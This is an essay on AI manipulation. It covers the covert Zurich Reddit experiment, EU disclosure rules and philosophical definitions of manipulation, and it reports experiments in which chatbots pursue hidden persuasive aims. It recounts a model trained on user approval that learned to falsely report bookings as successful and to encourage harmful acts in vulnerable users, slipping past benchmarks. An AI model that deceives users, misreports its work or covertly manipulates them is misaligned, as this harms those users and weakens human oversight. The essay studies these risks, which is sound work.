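The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and called it "psychological manipulation", as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports. They objected that nobody had consented and that the team had broken the forum's ban on AI comments. One moderator said the team had also broken Reddit's rule against impersonation, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied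 persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on its members. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, cites warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion. The researchers told the moderators that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They apologised for breaking them. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The university later said it was investigating and the results would remain unpublished, while Reddit considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing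 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers' defence might justify hiding that a machine wrote the comments, but it does not justify claiming to be a rape survivor. The invented identities also make the result harder to interpret. Because the three versions differed in style and personalisation, the number of deltas does not show how much the false testimony contributed.

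### The duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots and other interactive AI systems so that people learn by the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". Under the guidelines, one prominent notice is usually enough, but AI companions and systems that deal with vulnerable people will probably need to repeat it. They also say that an AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for.

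A system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks. Several of the answers Phillips received would therefore be hard to defend in the EU, even if the screen had shown a label. The law makes an exception when the user is obviously dealing with AI, but the Commission limits this to cases where there is almost no doubt. For example, a character in a single-player video game can qualify, but a lifelike robotic pet does not.

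It is debatable whether the guidelines would cover a case like Zurich. They cover bots on social media but exempt AI text that people have properly reviewed and sent as the main participants in a conversation. The Zurich team reviewed every comment, but they were checking for harm and posting as invented people, so it would be odd to call them the main participants.

### Whether disclosure reduces influence

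The European Commission wants the EU's new AI rules to reduce both deception and manipulation (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Most of the evidence suggests that a simple AI label does little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

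The label may have failed because it added no new information, since 98–99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. The study used issues on which people had previously been persuadable. It also required everyone to complete at least two rounds of conversation, whereas in real life some people would have left as soon as they read the instructions.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not change its effect, even when most of them wouldn't have guessed it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought that an AI had written it. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between those labeled as written by an AI, those labeled as written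 by a human expert and those without a label. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs even when people thought it was human.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought it was human. People who knew they were talking to an AI became about 7 points less confident in the theory. The drop was nearly twice as large among those who believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. This group also saw their partner as more neutral. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their health is at stake, and that they may have grown warier of AI. If so, a chatbot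 that poses as human gains influence on a subject where bad advice can be dangerous.

Learning about a chatbot's aims or leanings seems to put people on guard more reliably than learning that it is a machine. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also supports this. But telling people that they are talking to a machine can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change how much the machine influences them. They may mind having confided in a machine even if a person would have persuaded them too.

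### Deception and manipulation

If manipulation means bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning, a simple lie fits that definition poorly. A guest who books quickly because a chatbot falsely told her the hotel was nearly full has reasoned well from bad information. One definition of deception in Mahon's survey makes this reliance on reasoning explicit by requiring the deceiver to supply evidence. Under that definition, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that persuades him vampires exist, but not if he produces the belief by operating on Ben's brain, which bypasses Ben's reasoning.

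Someone who controls what you believe can often control what you conclude. Grotius thought that a lie violates the listener's freedom to judge, which is close to what people resent about manipulation. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's hidden instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative, although the instructions were the same in every group.

Still, deception and manipulation can each occur without the other. A delivery app manipulates couriers with accurate figures if it shows its worst-paid shifts late at night, when they are too tired to compare them. A chatbot that falsely tells a dying man that his son has forgiven him deceives him, even if he has no decisions left to make. Deception is therefore better understood as a separate wrong that manipulators often use. Telling the truth would end the chatbot's deception, but it would not help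 the couriers, who already have the right figures.

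## Manipulation: what it is and whether software can do it

Many people would call a delivery app manipulative if it saved its worst-paid shifts for tired couriers, even if it never threatened or lied to them. Philosophers have had trouble explaining why. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with ten tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and making someone doubt her own judgement. Some of these mislead the target and others wear her down, so a definition that fits one kind tends to miss the other.

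Three cases help to compare the definitions. The first is Anne Barnhill's, as retold in Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021). Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel guilty, thinks she should feel guilty, and hides nothing. Janice cancels the trip. In the second, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit before the cakes so that more people will take it. The third adapts an example from Cass Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025). An advertisement for a pill warns that people who don't take it are three times as likely to die of heart disease. This is true, but the risk rises only from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000.

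### Bypassing reason

The simplest account of manipulation, that it bypasses a person's reasoning, is too narrow if taken literally. Subliminal advertising would fit it if a message flashed on a screen could make you buy a drink without any thought, but it almost certainly can't. Janice thinks hard about her parents' fear, and someone who reads the advertisement thinks about her heart. Only the cafeteria example comes close, when a diner picks up an apple without noticing why.

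A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is far too broad because it includes cases that don't seem manipulative. A photograph of a diseased lung may frighten a smoker without telling him anything new. A job candidate may wear a good suit to an interview to make an impression, even though one suit is little evidence of how he'll dress or work once hired.

Massimo Renzo has a better version, in which manipulators exploit reason rather than bypass it. They interfere with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. This fits the couriers, who compare the shifts, but badly, because they are tired. Noggle worries that there are many kinds of reasons, and we need to know which ones count. Janice has a reason to spare her parents distress and a reason to see New York, and we can't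 work out from Renzo's definition alone how much weight each deserves.

### Trickery

In 1996, Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters. Shakespeare's Iago is the model manipulator, because he fills Othello with unfounded suspicion and jealousy. On this view, deception is one kind of manipulation. The heart advertisement is also manipulation, since it uses a true figure to cause more fear than the risk warrants.

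Whether someone counts as a manipulator can depend on who sets the standard. Noggle's early account, which Werner (2024) calls "influencer-centered" in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, used the influencer's own standard. On this account, Mike isn't manipulating Janice, however excessive her guilt may be, because he thinks she should feel guilty. Sunstein prefers an objective standard, which would make Mike a manipulator if her guilt really is excessive. But an objective standard, used alone, would also count honest mistakes as manipulation. If a friend sincerely believes that your harmless mole is cancer and frightens you into seeing a doctor, she causes unwarranted fear, but it would be odd to call her manipulative.

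Nagging is a harder counterexample. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may leave her parents with no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In his 2025 book, Noggle replies that parents who give in act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes. Sunstein objects that manipulators sometimes prevent mistakes, for example by getting someone to stop smoking. He acknowledges that this objection is weaker if a mistake can lie in how a person decides as well as in what she does.

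### Hidden influence

The most widely followed account in research on technology is Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), which defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user.

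A 2012 Facebook experiment shows the appeal of this account. For a week, the company's researchers changed the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Sunstein reports that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer themselves. Users had no practical way to discover that this was happening to them.

Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria "plausibly manipulative" because the layout works outside the diner's awareness and exploits a bias, but they add that its benefits might justify it. The advertisement is a less clear case, because readers know that it is meant to scare them but may not notice the missing baseline. The guilt trip is the main difficulty, because people can use guilt openly. Susser and colleagues suspect that those who do have usually tried to hide it and failed.

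That is hard to believe of Mike. Klenk also gives other examples. A worker openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink again so that she will lose a promotion. An expert in online marketing sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, knows exactly why she is seeing them, and still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk also argues that secrecy can't be essential to manipulation, because then a car salesman's flattery would stop being manipulative if the buyer saw through it. Whether manipulation occurred would depend on what the victim did. This argument is less convincing than Klenk's examples against the hidden-influence account, because deception also depends on the victim, and we can still blame a liar who fails.

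### Pressure short of coercion

It is easier to explain why guilt trips and nagging count as manipulation if manipulation is a kind of pressure. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug, but his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. He finds it awkward to resist, though not overwhelmingly difficult, and takes the drug. On this account, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most.

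If manipulation is a kind of pressure, Mike is plainly a manipulator. The cafeteria manager is not, because a diner who walks past the fruit faces no penalty, and neither is the advertiser, who warns of a danger but doesn't create it. Iago is the obvious counterexample to this view, because he can ruin Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

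Pressure is not always manipulation. For example, a customer might say she will go elsewhere unless the shop repairs her bicycle properly. Joel Rudinow, who defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness, counted pressure as manipulation only if the person applying it aimed it at such a weakness.

### Careless influence

Klenk's own account concerns why the influencer chose a method. M acts manipulatively toward S when:

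1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something by using some method.
2. M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition concerns why M chose this way of influencing S, not whether M cares that S has good reasons. The cafeteria manager may care very much about diners' health, but he put the fruit first because people take what they see first, and he would have done so even if it taught them nothing. On Klenk's view, he acts manipulatively. So does the advertiser, unless the wording was meant to inform readers. Klenk also counts the guilt trip as manipulation, although Mike could reply that his fear is itself a reason for Janice to stay.

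Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks sound arguments will win the election. If she would have switched to slogans had they polled better, she is careless in Klenk's sense, even though she gave voters the same arguments a rational persuader would have.

Klenk's account also counts a lot of innocent behaviour as manipulation. A mother who sings to calm a frightened child wants him to feel calm and doesn't care whether the song gives him a reason to. Klenk accepts this breadth because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But on his definition, we can't tell whether to worry about something just from knowing that it's manipulative.

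### Sunstein's account

Sunstein offers eight definitions of manipulation and says that none covers every case. Most differ in whether they limit manipulation to trickery or include any form of influence, and in whether they count lies. All of them describe manipulation as failing to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". For law and policy, he favours a definition that covers influence intended to affect thought or action but excludes lies and deception.

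On this account the advertisement is at least mildly manipulative, because someone chose the frightening comparison over the plain figures. Whether the guilt trip is manipulative depends on how much Janice learns from it. Sunstein describes a girl who cries when she hears that her mother can't come to the school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns from them how much the play matters to her daughter. Similarly, Mike's fear is worth mentioning once, because Janice learns something from it. By the tenth time she learns nothing new, and he is only trying to make her feel guilty.

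Sunstein thinks that a supermarket arranged to encourage impulse purchases manipulates its customers, but that a default option usually doesn't if it is not hidden and is easy to refuse. The cafeteria resembles both, and he would probably accept it if the manager were open about the layout and the cakes were easy to reach.

He admits that his definition is a little too broad. Talking to an adult as if she were six fails to respect her capacity to deliberate, but it isn't necessarily manipulative. The definition also fits love poorly, since people can manipulate each other into love, but few think they ought to fall in love by deliberating.

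| Account | Guilt trip | Fruit first | Frightening advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | Only if diners choose without thinking | No |
| Trickery | If the guilt is excessive (on Noggle's early version, if Mike thinks so) | No | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | If readers can't easily spot what is missing |
| Pressure | Yes | No | No |
| Careless influence | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the wording was chosen to inform |
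| Sunstein | Yes, once it stops informing her | Probably not | Yes, mildly |

No case gets the same answer in every row. Some philosophers conclude that the search for a definition is a mistake. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, and that cases can have more or fewer of them. Barnhill suggests asking directly which feature of an influence bothers us and whether it should. That approach is often better for software, but anyone asking whether software can manipulate at all still has to decide whether manipulation requires intent.

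### Nudges and hypernudges

The cafeteria is the standard example of a nudge, a term that Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made popular. A nudge steers people without coercing them by deliberately changing how they encounter a choice. Some nudges, such as nutrition labels, mostly inform, while others rely on quirks of judgement. For example, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon says 90% of patients survive than when she says 10% die.

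Defenders of nudges point out that no way of presenting choices is neutral. The surgeon has to say one figure first, and the manager has to put something at the front of the line. These defenders argue that if people will be steered anyway, steering them toward a good option can't be manipulative.

Noggle answers with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones, on his way to a job interview, is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. The story shows that the defence is incomplete, but not that the cafeteria manager does anything wrong. The manager could point out that the diners can see all the food and would probably approve of his purpose. The surgeon can give both figures and explain that they mean the same thing.

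Personalised software makes the neutrality defence much weaker. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) introduced the term for nudges that draw on large amounts of data. According to its abstract, algorithms find correlations that nobody would otherwise notice and use them to shape what each person sees, steering her attention and decisions towards what the designer prefers. The system also keeps changing what it shows her in response to what she does.

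Suppose the cafeteria moves to an app. The app detects that one customer buys cake at four o'clock after a run of meetings, so it puts cake at the top of her screen at that time. Her colleague, who gives in to crisps, sees crisps. The app has to put something first, but its choice doesn't have to depend on when she is tired. In a cafeteria, she could also have discussed the display with the person behind her in line, since both of them saw the same counter.

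Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. The report is evidence about what Facebook could infer at the time, but not about how the company used those inferences.

### The argument from intent

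According to one argument, software cannot manipulate anyone because manipulation requires intent, which software lacks, so only the people who make the software can manipulate anyone with it. As stated, the conclusion doesn't follow. If the makers didn't intend the influence either, the premises imply that nobody is manipulating the user.

Noggle imagines an algorithm that tests different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase some target behaviour. It may well keep some that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

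The first premise is doubtful even for people. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it, and that she needn't be aware of this aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Young children also manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans about other people's minds.

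When Klenk denies that manipulation needs intent, he means an intention to hide something or lead the victim astray. His first condition still requires an aim to influence her. A falling branch shows no regard for your reasons, but it isn't careless, because it has no aims. If software has no aims either, it can't be careless in Klenk's sense, although its makers can.

Klenk also suggests that it may be hard for machines to influence people without manipulating them, because a system that can't understand how one thing can be a reason for another can't aim to reveal reasons. In 2021, he supported this with the claim that most artificial intelligence couldn't grasp causes. That support is much weaker now, because a current language model can set out the reasons for and against buying a kettle perfectly well. It matters more whether its training rewarded it for doing so.

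The second premise depends on what "intent" means. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger use a functional definition. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This requires no feelings or inner life, and they stress that it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the definition to the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative".

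Someone who thinks intentions require a mind can accept that such planning occurs without calling it intent. Jessica Pepp and colleagues say machines manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm calls their influence "manipulation-like". As with coercion and deception, the choice of term matters more to someone assigning blame than to a customer who just wants the influence to stop.

### A shopping assistant that learns to mention scarcity

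Suppose a shop trains a chatbot only to raise sales. When customers sound calm, 10% of them buy a €50 kettle, whether or not the chatbot mentions that only three are left. When they sound anxious, perhaps because they have asked twice about delivery, 10% buy without the remark and 16% buy with it. The remark therefore raises expected revenue by €3 per anxious customer, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the low stock to anxious customers. The remark is always true, and nobody at the shop asked for it or knows about the pattern.

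Carroll and his co-authors describe AI manipulation in terms of four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram of the shop, arrows run from the remark to the customer's worry, from her worry to the purchase, and from the purchase to the reward. Because her worry is on a path to the reward, the assistant has an incentive to affect it. The shop could remove that path by preventing the assistant from talking about stock. However, an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because a poorly trained assistant might never discover that the remark works. An untrained assistant might also make the remark by chance.

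Intent separates a chance remark from a systematic pattern. Investigators could test for it by changing the conditions, as with the invented death in the airline refund case. They could retrain the assistant on simulated customers who don't respond to scarcity. If it then drops the remark, the remark was there for its effect on sales. This test is easier to pass than Ashton's own definition of intent, which also requires a system to foresee that its action will cause the result. The assistant may have learned only that certain words in a customer's message go with higher rewards, without representing anxiety. According to the paper, such internal models are hard to read in language models.

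Covertness is the extent to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. The customer knows that the shop wants to sell her a kettle, but not that the assistant mentioned the stock because she sounded worried. The paper leaves open which facts she would have to be unaware of, but the assistant's reason for mentioning the stock matters more here, since she would need to know it to discount the remark.

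Carroll and his co-authors think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They reason that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while someone who knows about it and doesn't accept it is being coerced. Neither description fits Janice, who can see what her father is doing, may resent it, and could still get on the plane.

On one definition the paper cites, the remark harms the customer if she would have been better off without it. It harmed her if she would otherwise have waited a day and found a cheaper kettle, but helped her if she needed one that week and they were about to sell out. The comparison is harder for systems that change what people want over months, because it isn't clear whether to compare them with a plain list of products, a competitor's assistant, or no assistant at all. This resembles the baseline problem in coercion. The paper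 suggests asking users beforehand what influence they want and afterwards whether they approve of the change, though the answers may be unwelcome to the company.

Deliberate influence is not always manipulation. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises is designed to change what she believes about maths, but that alone doesn't make it manipulative.

Who manipulates the anxious customer depends on the account:

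- **Bypassing reason:** Taken literally, nobody does, because she thinks about the remark before buying. On Renzo's version, the remark may well interfere with her reasoning, but he requires someone to interfere intentionally.
- **Trickery:** If new kettles arrive every Monday, her hurry is out of proportion, so her mental state is faulty. But Noggle's early account needs an agent who is deliberately trying to produce a state that the agent considers faulty, and nobody at the shop is doing that.
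- **Hidden influence:** The influence is covert and exploits a weakness. The shop didn't intend it, so only the assistant could be the manipulator, and only if functional intent is enough.
- **Pressure:** Nobody manipulates her. The assistant reports a shortage but doesn't impose a cost on her for refusing. This would change if the shop held back stock to create the shortage.
- **Careless influence:** The shop does. It set out to make people buy and didn't care whether the assistant's methods would show them reasons to. The assistant does too, if it has aims.
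- **Sunstein:** The shop probably does, since it intended to affect what customers do and built something that fails to respect their capacity to deliberate. His preferred definition doesn't say that it must have intended the disrespect.

Suppose an analyst notices and reports the pattern, and the managers keep it because sales are up. The shop is now knowingly using a hidden influence that exploits anxious people, so it counts as a manipulator on the hidden-influence and trickery accounts as well, even though the customer's experience hasn't changed. If only knowing manipulation counts, the shop has an incentive not to read its own chat logs. Klenk's account removes that incentive, which is a good reason to use something like it when judging companies, even if it is too broad for cases like a mother singing a lullaby.

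### Wrong in itself, or only when it harms

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways in which manipulation can be harmful. Process harm comes from the method itself, which undermines a person's ability to deliberate even if it fails to change her beliefs or behavior. Outcome harm occurs if the manipulation does change them, against her interests. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, separately measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how often people change their minds.

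Suppose three anxious customers see the scarcity remark. One ignores it, one buys a kettle and loves it, and one buys a kettle and then can't pay her phone bill. Only the third has a complaint if manipulation is wrong only when it harms people's interests, but all three do if it is wrong in itself.

Few philosophers think that harm to the target fully explains why manipulation is wrong. Noggle points out that people who agree a nudge benefits its target still argue about whether it is wrongfully manipulative. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives the Kantian objection that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. His other objection is welfarist: manipulation replaces the choice of the person who probably knows most about her own life with the choice of an outsider who knows less. This second objection is weaker when the outsider does know better,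 as a shop with years of customer data might claim to.

Other philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss argues that it leaves its target able to choose, and that courtship would be poorer without it. Cohen thinks that manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of it is small efforts to put people at ease. According to Sophie Gibert, manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) argues that a person can be fully autonomous even while someone manipulates her. Akbulut and colleagues say that manipulation always causes process harm, but they define it that way, so their claim can't settle the dispute.

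Most plausibly, manipulation usually counts against an action but can be outweighed or excused. An interrogator may manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and an audience agrees to let a playwright manipulate its emotions. The shop has neither excuse, because it isn't preventing a disaster and its customers never agreed to have their anxiety used to sell them kettles.

The choice also affects what investigators have to prove. If the method is objectionable, they can test the assistant on simulated customers and object before its release. If only harm counts, they must wait for losses and connect them to the remark. Even with the shop's own figures, that may be impossible for any individual customer, because nobody can tell which customers the remark swayed. About ten of every sixteen anxious customers who buy after seeing it would have bought anyway.

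## Experiments on manipulation by chatbots

Researchers have trained real language models similarly to the invented shop assistant that learned to mention scarcity. Others have given chatbots a hidden aim and let people talk to them. These experiments measure propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. A system that uses these techniques often but clumsily has a high propensity and a low efficacy.

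### Training on users' approval

Companies usually refine a language model with ratings from paid annotators. A company could instead train on ratings that users give for free. It would collect conversations with the current model, note which replies users gave a thumbs-up, and adjust the model to make those replies more probable and disliked replies less probable. It would then release the adjusted model, collect new conversations and repeat the process. Nobody records why a user approved of a reply, so a reply that solved a problem counts the same as one that concealed it.

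In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from users simulated by language models. Before this training, the model behaved safely in nearly all their scenarios. In one scenario, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. As training went on, it began to claim that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

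In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them all. When the researchers made 98% of users prefer sound advice, the model gave it to them but learned to encourage the other 2%, whom it identified from background details such as signs that they depended on the therapist. It did this even when the details included no description of anyone as gullible.

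Standard tests would probably have missed this, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful therapy replies, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful-looking conversations before training helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the false claims, but the model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

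When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. People who manipulate their relatives often believe they are acting for their relatives' good, too. But the model's written reasoning is weak evidence of whether it intended to manipulate anyone.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers had written the weakness into them. Williams and colleagues reply that running the loop on real people would be very expensive and might be unethical, and that a small minority of users who give this kind of approval is enough to produce the behaviour. This is a good reply, since 2% of a million users is 20,000 people. The researchers also found the same behaviour in larger models from another developer. The experiment can't show how many real users reward harmful replies. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports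 that developers do use this kind of training loop, repeatedly retraining many models on new batches of user feedback, and cites a 2025 disclosure by OpenAI about sycophancy as evidence of the risk.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published nine studies of people talking to Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people through online work platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each study covered one country and one subject (public policy, finance or health).

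Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then talked to a chatbot with a covert goal, such as winning support for live facial recognition, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics to achieve it. Another third talked to a chatbot with a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told this chatbot not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The remaining third read a set of cards, whose arguments also favoured one side. Everyone then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it.

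In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, $3 in the American version, to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a further $1 bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

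The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the finance studies, some people initially preferred the fund that the chatbot or the cards argued against. With the chatbot that had orders to manipulate, 327 of these people switched funds and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. People were not quite twice as likely to switch with the chatbot (65%) as with the cards (35%), so the odds ratio should not be read as the number of times more likely they were to switch.

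A ratio of 1 means that the chatbot did no better than the cards. In each cell below, the first number is for the chatbot told to manipulate and the second is for the chatbot given only a covert goal. A dagger marks results that did not differ significantly from the cards' results.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least halfway from their initial view to the extreme on the same side | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
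| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Signed the petition, or asked to see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Committed money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

The chatbots changed people's stated beliefs much more than their behavior. Even in finance, where the effects were largest, 62% of people staked their bonus after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate them, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

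In health, the chatbot with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Among people who were neutral or already leaned toward its position, 50% became much more convinced after talking to the chatbot, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stiff on medical subjects, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other customers. An odds ratio depends on the comparison as much as on the chatbot, so the low health figures are weak evidence that people are safe from manipulation about their health.

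The results also differed by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed significantly from each other in only five. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to become more convinced but more likely to commit to an action. The researchers conclude that results from one region may not hold in another. However, these comparisons pool people who talked to a chatbot with people who read cards, so they show that the populations responded differently to the task, but not that the chatbot had a larger or smaller effect in India.

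### Why frequent manipulation need not succeed

To measure the chatbots' propensity to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an outside group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings or their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the one given a covert goal but not told to manipulate.

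The researchers also ran simulated conversations, in which cues were more common overall. The rate in these conversations was 22.3% when the model had a covert goal and 1.9% when the researchers asked it only to help the user decide. Someone using the same model with no hidden sponsor should see few of these cues.

In the policy studies, the only ones in which the researchers counted cues, one chatbot used more than three times as many as the other, but the two did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. People were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the person's sources of information. These correlations are exploratory. Appeals to fear may put people off, but the model may also have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

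*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) suggests the opposite. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, people were more susceptible when the manipulation was more intense, and some effects lasted at least a week. The researchers varied the framing while keeping the tasks comparable, which is a better way to learn whether a tactic works than looking for correlations in conversations where the chatbot chose its own tactics. The two results are compatible if well-placed appeals to emotion work and crude ones backfire, a difference that a simple count of cues would miss.

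Akbulut and colleagues describe DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025) as a benchmark that tests single replies for dark patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking. A benchmark based only on what a model writes can detect process harm before anyone has used the model, but its scores can't be used to infer how many people the model would sway. A model that uses few manipulative cues may still be very effective, and one that constantly tries to make people feel guilty may be objectionable even if it persuades nobody.

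A count also depends on which cues are on the list. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts dark patterns in language models into those that shape beliefs, prolong use or steer decisions. The eight cues in the Google DeepMind studies don't include flattery or attempts to keep someone talking, so a model could do both often and still score low.

The AI judge adds further uncertainty. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline replies. Akbulut and colleagues point out that experts agreed with the judge more often than with the laypeople who had labelled the harder set. However, the experts' agreement with the judge was only 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough that it probably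 reflects a real difference, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Hidden objectives in money and personal life

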